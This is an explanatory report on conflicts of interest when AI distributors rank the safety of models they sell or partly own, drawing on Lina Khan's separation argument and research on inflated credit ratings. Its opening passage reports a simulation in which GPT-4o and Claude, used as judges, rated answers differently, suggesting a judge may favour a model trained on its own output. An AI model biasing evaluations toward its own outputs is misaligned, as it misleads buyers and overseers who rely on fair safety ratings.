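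Bansal and Maini ran a simulation to test whether an evaluator could favour a client unintentionally. Two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stood in for two companies that both write training data and evaluate the resulting models. Each generated answers to 10,000 instructions. Bansal and Maini then trained one copy of a small Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. They had both copies answer 805 new questions, and used GPT-4o and Claude to pick the better answer to each one.

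GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, almost an even split. Claude preferred that copy only 39.1% of the time. On the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, the copy had a 7-point lead with GPT-4o as judge and an 81-point deficit with Claude. Both judges read the same answers, and nobody had asked either to favour the copy trained on its own output.

The simulation didn't test the effect of shareholdings, because neither judge had money at stake, and it can't establish which judge was closer to the truth. But it shows a weakness in relying on disclosure. Using a second judge immediately revealed a disagreement that a statement of financial interests would have missed. The automated evaluator that decides whether an answer is harmful could have similar leanings, and an outsider could look for them by scoring the same answers with a different evaluator.

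### Keeping sellers and owners out of rating

People who want structural separation doubt that anyone can supervise so many small decisions. The best-known advocate of separation is Lina Khan, a legal scholar who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, from 2021 to 2025. In *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), Khan argued that dominant online platforms should not compete with the businesses that depend on them. She discussed Amazon's shop, Google's search engine and Apple's App Store, but not AI models or safety ratings.

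Khan based her argument on a long American tradition of keeping certain businesses apart. Lawmakers separated them without waiting for proof of abuse. Under their approach, she wrote, "the incentive and ability are deemed a sufficient threat", and whether a company acts on them is secondary. This is a much lower burden of proof than an auditor faces. To justify separation, a critic of Microsoft's leaderboard would need to show only that Microsoft profits more from some models than others and controls their ranking, both of which are easy to establish.

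The separation of banking from commerce is probably Khan's closest historical example to a safety ranking. A bank has to judge other companies before it lends to them. Khan explained that if it also owned a copper business, it might charge rival copper companies more for credit or refuse to lend to them. Lawmakers feared that such decisions would distort a whole industry. A distributor that ranks its own models against a competitor's is in much the same position, though a poor safety rank would usually do less damage than being unable to borrow.

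She uses another example to answer the point that distributors already have the staff and equipment. In the early 1970s, American telephone companies wanted to use their spare computing capacity to sell data processing. Their regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, acknowledged that this might lower costs but decided that the potential for abuse outweighed the benefits, because the telephone companies could discriminate against data-processing firms that needed their lines.

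Advocates of separation have to decide how much ownership is too much. Khan recounts a dispute over a law that stopped railways from carrying goods they had produced themselves. In 1909, Justice John Harlan of the US Supreme Court wanted to extend it to goods from any company in which a railway held shares, but the majority disagreed. A rule that followed the majority might stop Microsoft from rating its own Phi models but let it rate OpenAI's, since it owns only part of OpenAI. For safety ratings, Harlan's stricter reading makes more sense, because a minority shareholder also gains from a good rank.

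Khan considered gentler remedies and found most of them inadequate. One was a special tribunal, modelled on one for American cable television, where a business could complain that a platform had treated it unfairly. The business would have to show that its product was comparable to the platform's own, that the platform treated it worse because it was unaffiliated, and that this seriously harmed its ability to compete. She thought small companies would struggle to detect subtle discrimination and would hesitate to accuse a business partner they depended on. The process can be slow even for large companies. After Bloomberg complained in 2011 that Comcast had given its channel a poor position in the channel lineup, regulators took more than two years to reach a final decision.

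A small AI developer that suspected Microsoft of ranking its model unfairly would face each of these problems. It would not know how Microsoft had chosen the benchmark, and it might depend on Foundry for much of its income. Two years later, it would probably have replaced the model several times. The same objections apply to outside checks if auditors act only on complaints. They apply less if an auditor examines every edition of a ranking, because nobody has to complain first.

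Khan conceded that separation can raise prices, since two companies may each add a margin where only one did before, and that it can leave a platform with less reason to invest. These drawbacks apply to the separation she proposed, which would force companies to give up whole lines of business. Removing only the safety ranking would have far smaller drawbacks, because Microsoft could keep its marketplace, its shares and its own models while someone else did the ranking.

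If a separation rule barred distributors from ranking the safety of models they sell, there is a risk that nobody else would do it. Amazon and Google have no known safety rankings of their own, so they already behave as the rule would require, and their customers have less information about safety as a result. Separation would improve on this only if an independent organisation had the money and access to test the same models. A ranker that owns no shares in developers may also still have a conflict of interest because they are its customers, as with Scale AI.

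Khan's reasoning also does not fully apply to AI ratings. The separations she studied applied to companies that controlled an essential route to market, and officials lifted all of them except the one in banking once producers had other routes. Anthropic has other ways to sell Claude, so a bad rank on Foundry would not shut it out of the market. The case for separating raters has to rest more on the buyers, who rely on a rating because they can't check it. Buyers can be in that position even when the distributor isn't dominant.

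As FTC chair, Khan opened an inquiry into the cloud companies' AI investments. Axios' *FTC chair Khan* (2024) reported that she was looking for evidence that Microsoft, Google and Amazon demanded computing contracts, board seats or exclusive deals in return for their money. The FTC (2025) published a staff report on these partnerships shortly before she left office. According to Lichtenberg, she told Axios in November 2026 that the cloud companies' stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

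She is equally sceptical of companies' promises to restrain themselves. After AI leaders signed a voluntary agreement at the White House in September 2026, she said that "self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). She cited the record of social media companies over the previous decade. That record is a reason to doubt a distributor that promises to rank fairly. But social media companies were mostly resisting rules on their own products, and their record doesn't show how accurately Microsoft measures other companies' products.

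### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Someone who favours disclosure could support separation given enough evidence that owners distort ratings, and Khan's supporters might accept a distributor's ranking if audits reliably caught favouritism.

The most basic dispute is whether a financial stake distorts ratings at all. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about security risks in Anthropic's most advanced models. The US government then ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using them. If the report is right, Amazon raised these concerns despite owning a large part of Anthropic, which complicates the assumption that a stake distorts ratings.

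However, the report relied on a single unnamed source, and Amazon also had interests opposed to its stake in Anthropic, since the two companies compete and a serious security failure in a model Amazon sells could harm its customers. A stake might also have no effect on a company's decision to warn about a grave danger but still influence its choice between two defensible ways of weighting a benchmark, which would attract no attention. Credit ratings provide much more evidence, because agencies rated thousands of bonds whose sellers were paying them.

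People also disagree about whether concern for reputation restrains a rater who stands to gain. Microsoft has sold software to businesses for decades, and it could lose far more from a scandal over rigged rankings than it would make by moving one model up two places. The advisers in the coin experiment had no such reputation to protect, so they may have exaggerated more than an established company would. But bias damages a company's reputation only if people discover it. Concern for reputation should therefore deter a company from inventing scores, which outsiders can expose by rerunning a benchmark, but do little to stop it from choosing tests that favor the models it profits from.

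Regulators and researchers can test the narrower question of whether companies that rank products actually favour their own. A motive to do so may never affect the result if the people who run the tests don't know or care what the company owns. Defenders of distributors would expect a distributor's own models to rank about where independent tests put them. Khan would expect them to rank higher, in line with findings by European and Indian competition authorities that Google favoured its own services in search results.

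The last disagreement is about which remedy works. Outside checks require auditors who can see the unpublished results and don't need the distributor's approval to stay in business. Separation requires an independent ranker who can pay for the testing without selling something to the developers. If either remedy failed, it could leave buyers worse off than Microsoft's present leaderboard does. A weak audit would make a biased ranking seem more credible than it should, and a separation rule without an independent ranker would leave customers choosing on quality, price and speed alone.

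## Did conflicts of interest inflate credit ratings before 2008?

Credit ratings are the best-studied case of raters who profit from the products they rate. A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Weill (2010), testifying for the rating agency Moody's, called it a "probabilistic rank ordering of future credit risk". It resembles a safety ranking because it sorts products from safer to riskier for buyers who can't easily check them.

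The agencies Moody's, S&P and Fitch issue most credit ratings. The scale runs from AAA, the safest grade, down to C, and each step is called a notch. Bonds graded BBB− or higher are investment grade, and the rest are speculative, or "junk". Moody's writes its grades slightly differently (Aaa for AAA), but the scales match.

### How mortgages became AAA bonds

A bank can pool thousands of its home loans and sell investors the right to the repayments as a mortgage-backed security, or mortgage bond. The bank usually divides the security into slices that take losses in a fixed order.

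Suppose a $100 million pool of loans has a bottom slice of $5 million, a middle slice of $15 million and a top slice of $80 million. If borrowers fail to repay $12 million, the bottom slice loses everything, the middle slice loses $7 million and the top slice loses nothing. Because the lower slices absorb the first $20 million of losses, the top slice can earn an AAA rating even though many of the loans are risky.

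Banks then repeated the process. They bought lower slices of many mortgage bonds, pooled them and cut the pool into new slices, the largest of which were again rated AAA. The result was a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. Its top slice is safe only if the mortgage bonds in the pool are unlikely to fail together. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official US report on the crisis (2011), contrasts coin tosses, which don't affect each other, with a loaf of bread, in which one mouldy slice usually means others are mouldy too.

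AAA slices were the easiest to sell, so a bank earned more from a pool when the agency allowed a larger AAA slice. The agency set that size through its assumptions about losses. If the agency required a cushion of only $15 million in the example above, the bank could sell $85 million of AAA bonds backed by the same loans.

### Who paid for the ratings

Investors originally paid for ratings by subscription. The agencies switched to issuer-pays in 1970, so that the seller of a bond pays the agency that rates it, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the 2011 report of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The subcommittee's summary of that report, *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011), puts the fees at up to $135,000 for a mortgage bond and up to $750,000 for a CDO.

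An agency that demanded a bigger cushion against losses than its competitors risked losing the fee, because the bank could take the deal elsewhere. According to the Risk.net article *Rating agencies "sold their souls"*, Moody's chief executive, Ray McDaniel, complained in a March 2007 email that the market "penalizes quality" by giving the work to whichever agency asked for the smallest cushion. He added that he routinely set his team leaders targets for both rating quality and market share.

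Ratings shopping, in which an issuer asks several agencies for a grade and publishes only the best one, can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose each of three agencies grades a bond one notch too high a quarter of the time, one notch too low a quarter of the time and correctly otherwise, and their errors are unrelated. The best of the three grades is too high 58% of the time, and on average it is more than half a notch too high. Investors who see only that grade have no sign that it may be inflated.

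Shopping alone does not explain the CDO ratings. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* compared AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P with slices that had only one rating. The slices with two AAA ratings defaulted more often. If shopping were the whole problem, they should have been safer, because their issuers had no lower rating to hide. The study also found that agencies adjusted their ratings upwards when a competitor made more lenient assumptions.

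### What the official inquiries found

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, used Moody's as its case study. Gary Witt, who had managed one of Moody's CDO teams, told the commission's staff that the company had no good model of the correlations between mortgage bonds (how likely they were to fail together), so analysts "made them up". Witt developed a better method, but Moody's did not apply it to CDO ratings for another year. He also won approval to check some CDOs against the mortgage bonds inside them, but a contract dispute stopped him from buying the software.

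When Moody's did update its assumptions, it based them on years when house prices were rising and few borrowers missed payments. It raised the correlation for bonds from the same region, but the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that its other technical choices lowered the correlation. After the crash, Moody's adopted correlations two to three times as high.

Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, showed that the three agencies' combined annual revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007. Most of the increase came from complex products such as these. Moody's gave AAA ratings to 42,625 residential mortgage bonds between 2000 and 2007, including 9,029 in 2006 alone, according to HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. By comparison, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission counted only six private-sector companies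 in the United States with an AAA rating in early 2010.

Senate investigators obtained internal emails that connect leniency to lost business more directly. In one exhibit from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, dated May 2004, an S&P employee reported losing a huge mortgage deal to Moody's and blamed S&P's stricter criteria. In 2005 Frank Parisi, a managing director at S&P, wrote that the agency had chosen to "massage" its numbers on subprime loans (mortgages to borrowers with poor credit) to preserve market share, according to Computerworld's *Bank email archives thrown open in financial crash report*. A month later he objected that bending the criteria to win deals put the whole S&P business at risk.

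The agencies began mass downgrades in July 2007. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put on warning more than 6,300 mortgage bonds and 1,900 CDOs, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the agencies eventually cut to junk more than 90% of the AAA ratings they had given mortgage bonds in 2006 and 2007. The Commission found that Moody's downgraded 83% of the mortgage bonds it had rated AAA in 2006, counting downgrades of any size. The Senate's figure is higher even though it counts only cuts to junk, probably because it covers only subprime bonds.

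The emails are strong evidence that people at the agencies knew leniency brought in business, and that some of them thought it was affecting the ratings, but they are weaker evidence of how large the effect was. Investigators picked them from a very large collection, and Parisi's objection is a sign that some staff resisted. The downgrades don't show the size of the effect either, since a rater without a conflict of interest could also have misjudged the housing market. To separate the effect of the conflict from ordinary error, researchers needed a benchmark for what the ratings should have been.

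### Measuring how far ratings were inflated

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) compared the size of the AAA slice in each of 916 CDOs with the size implied by a leading rating agency's own main model. They found that the agency frequently made the slice bigger than its model implied. In a working version of the study, which covers CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, they put the average increase at 12.1%.

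The CDOs with the largest upward adjustments to the rating model's output suffered more severe downgrades than the others, and the model's own output was a more accurate guide to risk than the published ratings. An adjustment isn't necessarily biased, because an analyst may know something about a deal that the model leaves out, but if that were the reason here, these CDOs should have held up at least as well as the others. The largest adjustments also went to CDOs for which the model allowed the smallest AAA slices, so the adjustments pushed those slices towards the size that banks wanted.

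*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) tested whether charging issuers affects ratings by comparing Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. Moody's started charging companies for corporate bond ratings in 1970, but S&P continued to charge investors until 1974. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. Once S&P also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was limited to bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or had lower credit quality, where a conflict of interest should matter most.

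Two other studies looked at whether agencies favoured their best customers. He, Qian and Strahan (2012), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, compared mortgage bonds from large and small issuers. For bonds sold between 2004 and 2006, investors demanded higher interest from large issuers than from small ones with similar ratings, and the large issuers' bonds later lost more of their value. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business, especially for complex deals and during the boom. Efing and Hau compared ratings for the same issuer across agencies and deals, so differences in quality between issuers would not explain this result.

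The study by He and his colleagues offers some support for letting distributors rank the models they profit from if they disclose the conflict of interest. Investors seem to have suspected that large issuers' bonds had inflated ratings and demanded extra interest to compensate. The extra interest was not enough, since those bonds still lost more when the market fell.

### Moody's and the companies its owners held

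Those studies all concern fees, but Microsoft's main conflict of interest is that it owns part of OpenAI. The closest parallel is in a study of Moody's shareholders. For the decade after Moody's became an independent public company in 2000, its two largest shareholders were Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, and Davis Selected Advisors, a fund manager. They owned on average 16.4% and 6.9% of Moody's, and they also held shares in many companies whose bonds Moody's rated. A better rating lets a company borrow more cheaply, which benefits its shareholders.

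*Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017) found that Moody's rated the bonds of those companies more favourably than S&P or Fitch did. An earlier draft, *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (2015), describes the method in detail. It covers 9,550 new bonds that 972 companies issued between 2001 and 2010 and that both Moody's and S&P rated.

The draft counts a bond as related to Moody's owners if it meets two conditions. First, one of the issuing company's shareholders must have owned at least 5% of Moody's for the previous 12 quarters, which only Berkshire and Davis did. Second, the company must have made up at least 0.25% of that shareholder's portfolio in each of the previous four quarters. These conditions left 927 related bonds.

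Comparing these bonds directly with the others would prove little, because Berkshire tends to buy shares in strong companies, and strong companies deserve good ratings. The researchers therefore compared Moody's with S&P on the same bond. They turned each grade into a number, with higher numbers for worse grades, and estimated:

*S&P's number − Moody's number = ownership effect × (1 if related, 0 if not) + effects of other characteristics*

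If both agencies give a strong company the same high grade, the difference between their ratings is zero, so the company's strength alone cannot create an ownership effect. The other characteristics included the company's size, debt and profitability, the bond's size and maturity, the industry and the quarter of issue. The estimated ownership effect was 0.467 notches in favour of related bonds, roughly as if Moody's had rated every second related bond one notch higher.

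If ownership was the cause, the effect should grow with the owner's interest. The results mostly fit that pattern.

| Group of bonds | Moody's rating compared with S&P's |
|---|---|
| All related bonds | 0.467 notches higher |
| Issued by Davis's large holdings | 0.45 notches higher |
| Issued by Berkshire's large holdings | 0.588 notches higher |
| Top tenth by the size of the owners' stake in the issuer | 0.73 notches higher |
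| Top tenth by how long the owners had held the issuer | 0.74 notches higher |
| Issued by large holdings of Moody's short-term shareholders | No significant difference |

Moody's was also slower to downgrade related bonds. Kedia and colleagues found 398 cases in which Moody's and S&P made the same downgrade within a year of each other. Moody's lagged S&P by about 71 days more on related bonds than on others. It was no faster to upgrade related bonds, but only five of the matching upgrades were for related companies, too few to conclude much from.

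The benefit to each borrower was modest. A rating one notch higher from Moody's went with an interest rate about 0.26 percentage points lower. For an average bond of $325 million, the saving from the ownership effect is:

*0.467 × 0.26% × $325 million ≈ $395,000 a year*

If issuers saved that much on each of the 927 related bonds, they would together have paid about $366 million less a year. A shareholder with 10% of each issuer would have gained about $37 million a year before tax, spread over hundreds of bonds. That is very little for Berkshire, so a campaign by Buffett to influence Moody's analysts seems unlikely. The small sums fit better with a subtle bias, such as analysts being slightly more generous to companies they associated with an important shareholder.

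Investors could have corrected for this, because Berkshire and Davis disclosed their shareholdings every quarter. The researchers found no sign that they did. A higher rating from Moody's lowered the interest rate on related bonds by about as much as it did on others. Professional investors apparently didn't adjust for a publicly disclosed conflict, so customers may not adjust Microsoft's leaderboard for its stake in OpenAI either.

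### Objections to the ownership study

The researchers looked at companies that Berkshire or Davis already held before Moody's became independent. In the 1990s, Moody's did not rate these companies more favourably than S&P did. It began to do so only after Berkshire and Davis had also become shareholders in Moody's. That timing makes it hard to attribute the better ratings to Moody's and Berkshire both valuing certain qualities in a company more than S&P did.

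The possibility that Moody's knew more about these companies is harder to rule out. The researchers found no evidence that the favourable ratings went with a lower risk of default, as estimated from the companies' share prices and debts. Nor did the market for insurance against default react more strongly when Moody's changed a related company's rating, as it should have if those changes carried extra information. But that second test rested on only about 34 cases, because Moody's made about half of the 1,703 rating changes and only about 4% of those concerned related companies. None of the new related bonds defaulted within two years of issue, so actual defaults can't be used to judge which agency was right. The study is therefore better evidence that ownership changed the ratings than that it made them less accurate.

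Moody's move to public ownership is another possible cause. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2014), in *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, had already found that Moody's became more favourable than S&P to issuers in general after it went public. This general shift cannot by itself explain why related companies gained more than others, but it could if the related companies also happened to be better customers. The later study's controls would only partly capture that.

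Moody's told the Financial Times that its owners' shareholdings had "absolutely no bearing" on its ratings and that it kept analysts apart from the commercial side (Alloway, 2014, *Moody's in new conflict of interest claim*). Rajgopal, one of the researchers, acknowledged that the evidence was statistical and circumstantial. He said the favouritism could be subconscious, or the rated companies could be driving it. No one has produced a document in which a Moody's shareholder asked for a better rating.

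In April 2009 Moody's cut Berkshire's own rating two notches from AAA (McIntyre 2009, *Buffett & Berkshire*), so it did not always protect its largest shareholder. But this was a very visible decision, made during a financial crisis about a company whose grade every investor would notice. Moody's could still have tilted its ratings of hundreds of less prominent bonds by an average of half a notch. Likewise, Amazon's reported warning about Anthropic's models doesn't rule out a small bias in its less visible evaluations.

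There is also some evidence from S&P, which belonged to the publisher McGraw-Hill. Goldman Sachs was a large long-term shareholder of McGraw-Hill for three quarters, and S&P rated new bonds more favourably when they came from companies in which Goldman had large holdings. The published study calls this evidence "weak", and one shareholder over nine months is too small a sample to support a firm conclusion.

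*Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, a later preprint, used a different method to study Moody's and Berkshire. It estimated how the ratings of Berkshire-affiliated companies would have developed without that link, using a weighted mix of other companies as the comparison. By 2005, the actual ratings were nearly two notches higher than the estimate, compared with half a notch in the earlier study, and the gap then gradually closed. Both studies found higher ratings for companies linked to Berkshire, but their estimates differ too much for either to be a reliable measure of how a large shareholding affects ratings. Ownership also does not easily explain why the gap closed, because Berkshire held at least 12.1% of Moody's throughout the decade.

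### Could the agencies have been honestly wrong?

The agencies say they misjudged the housing market along with everyone else. Replying to the Senate report, S&P said it regretted not foreseeing the speed and extent of the downturn, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*. Witt (2010), who had criticised Moody's models, argued that the agencies received far more blame than their mistakes justified.

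Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) explained in *The Economics of Structured Finance* that pooling and slicing magnifies errors, so a modest misjudgment about the underlying loans can become a huge one about the top slice. As an illustration, a hypothetical CDO holds ten mortgage bonds, each with a 5% chance of failing, and its top slice loses money only if at least four of them fail.

| Assumption about the ten bonds | Chance that the top slice loses money |
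|---|---|
| Each has a 5% chance of failing, independently | 0.1% |
| Each has a 10% chance of failing, independently | 1.3% |
| Each has a 32% chance of failing in a housing bust and a 2% chance otherwise, and a bust has a 10% chance | 4.0% |

Doubling the chance that each bond fails makes the top slice about 12 times as risky. In the last row, each bond still has a 5% chance of failing overall, but the bonds tend to fail together, which makes the top slice about 40 times as risky as in the first row. Analysts who had seen only years of rising house prices could easily have missed the possibility of a bust, even if they never thought about fees.

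This explains much of the damage, so the 90% downgrade figure doesn't measure bias. But this explanation doesn't account for the results for Moody's shareholders, or for why the adjustments Griffin and Tang found on top of the model's output mostly favoured the banks. The shareholder results concern corporate bonds, and S&P faced the same economy when it rated them.

A conflict of interest can also keep honest errors from being corrected. Moody's had little reason to look for mistakes that brought in business. Witt told the Commission that his team was always short of staff and worked on new methods in its spare time, even as CDO revenue grew. Errors that favoured banks could therefore last longer than errors that lost Moody's deals, even if nobody decided to inflate a rating.

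Another objection is that the mortgage ratings were not as bad as the downgrades suggest. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, tracked what privately issued US mortgage bonds paid investors up to 2013. The AAA bonds had lost 2.3% on average, and the subprime AAA bonds did particularly well. Such small losses are compatible with mass downgrades to junk, because a downgrade reflects a greater risk of loss, and the loss itself can still be small.

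An average loss of 2.3% is still high for a grade that is supposed to mean almost no risk, and the losses were concentrated in a small share of the bonds. Ospina and Uhlig studied mortgage bonds, whereas Griffin and Tang found their adjustments in CDOs, which banks built from riskier slices of such bonds. Ospina and Uhlig's results are a good reason to doubt that conflicts of interest made most AAA mortgage ratings worthless. They do not show whether Moody's favoured its shareholders' companies, since a rating can be slightly too generous without the bond ever defaulting.

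### What carries over to AI safety rankings

No developer is known to pay Microsoft for a place on its safety leaderboard, so the evidence about rating fees applies only loosely to Microsoft. A developer that dislikes its score can't threaten to take its fee to another ranker. Microsoft's marketplace fees mostly reward it for making the whole catalogue look safe. The closest equivalent in credit ratings is the banks' desire for bigger AAA slices, which made products look safer without necessarily favouring one bank over another.

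The ownership study applies better to AI distributors. Moody's own income did not rise when a company in Berkshire's portfolio borrowed more cheaply, so its analysts could at most please a shareholder with a favorable rating. Microsoft owns its OpenAI shares itself, so its motive is more direct, and the sums are much larger. However, Moody's executives routinely dealt with its largest shareholders, while the people who run HarmBench at Microsoft may have nothing to do with its investments.

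Many investors also had a legal reason to want high ratings. Kedia and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar Frank Partnoy, report that from 1991 the US securities regulator limited how much low-rated short-term debt money market funds could hold. Banks and insurers could hold less capital against highly rated bonds. An investor who suspected that an AAA rating was too generous might still have bought the bond because regulators would accept it. Microsoft's leaderboard has no comparable legal role, so a customer who doubts a ranking can ignore it. This gives developers less reason to press for inflated scores. They would have more reason if regulators or insurers began to rely on a distributor's safety score.

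Anyone with access to a model can also check its safety score within days by repeating HarmBench. In 2006 nobody could rerun a credit rating, and investors had to wait for a housing crash to learn how the bonds would perform. But rerunning HarmBench can't show why Microsoft chose it. The Moody's and S&P study is a better guide to that choice because it compared one rater's final judgment with another's.

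The researchers needed thousands of bonds to detect a tilt of half a notch. Microsoft ranks far fewer models, so a similar tilt could be impossible to distinguish from chance but might still reverse the order of two models with nearly equal scores. A before-and-after test would make better use of the small sample. Microsoft launched the leaderboard before it invested in Anthropic, so a researcher with dated copies of the old rankings could check whether Claude's position improved after the investment relative to its position in independent tests.

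## Do reputation and competition keep raters honest?

Rating agencies have long argued that inflating their grades would hurt their business, because investors would stop trusting them and issuers would then stop paying. According to Becker and Milbourn's *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), S&P told a stock analyst in June 2007 that reputation mattered more to it than revenue. Moody's chief executive Ray McDaniel, who had complained that the market penalised quality, also stressed the value of his company's reputation.

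A distributor can make the same argument about its safety ranking. If it thinks only about money, it will inflate a model's rank only when:

*gain now > chance of discovery × value of the reputation lost*

On the earlier assumptions, if a distributor owns 14.6% of a developer, moving $10 million of yearly sales to that developer is worth about $22 million to the distributor. Suppose the distributor could move those sales in any of three ways. The chances and losses below are invented.

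| What the distributor does | Chance of discovery | Business lost if customers find out | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a score | 60% | $500 million | $300 million |
| Leaves out a competitor's good result | 10% | $300 million | $30 million |
| Picks the benchmark that suits the model | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million |

Inventing a score would be foolish, but picking a convenient benchmark would gain the distributor almost nine times what it could expect to lose. A debatable choice of benchmark is harder to detect than a forged number, and customers forgive it more easily. The omission is a close call, and if it came to light only after three years and the distributor discounted future losses by 10% a year, the expected loss would fall to $22.5 million, barely more than the gain.

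The inequality covers only deliberate favouritism. Fear of discovery reduces unintentional bias only if it makes the company check its own choices.

### When reputation stops working

Economists have built several models of rating agencies to find out when this restraint fails. In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) studied an agency with no competitors. The agency is either truthful or opportunistic, and an opportunistic agency reports whatever earns it the most over time. Investors can't tell which type it is, so they revise their opinion based on its ratings and which products fail. The agency collects a fee only for a good rating, because a product with a bad rating never reaches the market, and the fee rises with the agency's reputation.

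An opportunistic agency therefore gains most from a false grade when investors trust it most, which is also when it has little more trust to earn. Suppose such an agency would inflate the grades of half the bad products it sees. An investor who is 50% sure that an agency is truthful becomes 67% sure after it gives a bad grade. An investor who is already 95% sure becomes only 97% sure, so the agency has given up a large fee for a small increase in trust.

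A rating agency with a good reputation has more to lose by inflating ratings, but whether that keeps it honest depends on where its money comes from. If enough of its income comes from other work, the agency stays honest to protect that income. If most of its income comes from rating complex products, Mathis and colleagues found that it becomes lax, and that it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough. It can go through cycles of building trust with accurate ratings and then using that trust to profit from inflated ones.

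Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, paid more attention to the buyers. In their model a bond is equally likely to be good or bad. Good bonds never default and bad ones sometimes do. The agency gets an imperfect signal of which kind it is looking at, and the seller pays only if it decides to publish the grade. Nobody pays to publish a bad grade, so an agency with a bad signal earns its fee only by lying. If a bond with a good grade then defaults, investors learn whether the agency lied, and they ignore a liar's ratings from then on. The agency inflates when:

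*fee > chance that the bad signal is right × chance that a bad bond defaults × value of the reputation*

For example, if the signal is right 90% of the time, bad bonds default 30% of the time and the agency's reputation is worth $20 million, a lie has an expected cost of $5.4 million, so the agency would turn down a $3 million fee. If good times cut the default rate of bad bonds to 10%, the expected cost falls to $1.8 million and the agency would take the same fee.

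Sophisticated investors understand the agency's motives and won't pay extra for a grade they know is inflated. A seller therefore gains from a false grade only through trusting investors, who take every grade at face value, and will pay the agency a larger fee when there are more of them. Bolton and colleagues expect a boom to bring more trusting investors and a smaller chance of getting caught. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro use a model in which the value of a reputation changes with the economy, and also find that ratings are likely to be less accurate in booms.

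In Bolton and colleagues' model, adding a second agency made matters worse across a wide range of conditions. A second grade could give investors more information, but the seller could choose to publish only the better one, and in those conditions the harm from this outweighed that benefit.

Ratings can also become inflated without any dishonesty for investors to punish. Skreta and Veldkamp asked in 2009 why inflation had become a problem only recently, when issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s. They assumed that every agency gives an unbiased forecast, that the seller chooses which forecasts to publish, and that some investors don't allow for the unpublished ones. They identified the growing complexity of products as the trigger. Honest agencies disagree more about a complicated product, so its seller gains more by choosing which ratings to publish.

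In the earlier example of ratings shopping, each agency graded the bond too high 25% of the time, so the best of three honest grades was too high 58% of the time. If the bond were so simple that each agency graded it too high 5% of the time, the best of three would be too high only 14% of the time.

This model fits safety rankings best, with benchmarks in place of agencies. A distributor can choose among many honestly made tests, and the researchers who made them have done nothing that could damage their reputations. The more the tests disagree, as Cisco's two formats did over Gemini and Nova Lite, the more the distributor gains by choosing after seeing the results.

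Caring about reputation can even introduce errors. In their survey *Credit Rating Industry*, Jeon and Lovo (2013) describe a model by Mariano in which an agency wants to look accurate but doubts its own evidence. When most people already expect a particular outcome, the agency ignores its evidence and gives the grade they expect. Similarly, a company might hesitate to publish a test result that ranked a famous AI model last.

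Some economists are less pessimistic. In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley (2014) built a model in which reputation keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay for them. An earlier study by Covitz and Harrison, which Becker and Milbourn cite, found that reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002. The arrival of new competitors is another test, because it changed the pressure on the established agencies.

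### Fitch's growth and the quality of ratings

Fitch was a minor agency until new managers recapitalised it in 1989. It merged with another agency in 1997 and bought two more in 2000. In the median industry, its share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. In real estate, its average share rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006, but in air, water, truck and pipeline transport it rose only from 12% to 15%.

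Becker and Milbourn used this unevenness to examine how competition affected Moody's and S&P. They calculated Fitch's share from about 1.1 million bond ratings and asked whether the two older agencies' ratings changed more in the industries where Fitch grew faster. They measured quality in three ways:

| Measure | What happened where Fitch had a larger share |
|---|---|
| Level of ratings | A share 14 percentage points larger went with a rating one notch higher for about one firm in five |
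| Link between ratings and bond yields | About a third weaker at a high Fitch share than at a low one |
| Prediction of default within three years | Junk-rated firms were 2.2 times as likely to default as investment-grade firms, compared with 7.7 times at a low Fitch share |

"High" and "low" mean the 75th and 25th percentiles of Fitch's share. The default result is the most worrying for investors, because an investment-grade rating was much less useful for predicting which firms would fail. That result comes from one version of the analysis and uses only S&P's ratings. The effect on rating levels was smaller when the researchers followed the same firms over time, at about one firm in nine.

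Fitch does not seem to have grown fastest in industries whose ratings were going to rise anyway. Becker and Milbourn found no link between its market share and an industry's profits or borrowing, and the bonds that Fitch rated tended to have *lower* grades from Moody's and S&P. Firms' accounts predicted defaults as well as before, so defaults had not simply become harder to predict. Ratings shopping is also an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every corporate bond whether or not the issuer paid. The effect was strongest for heavily indebted firms, which had the most to gain from a better grade.

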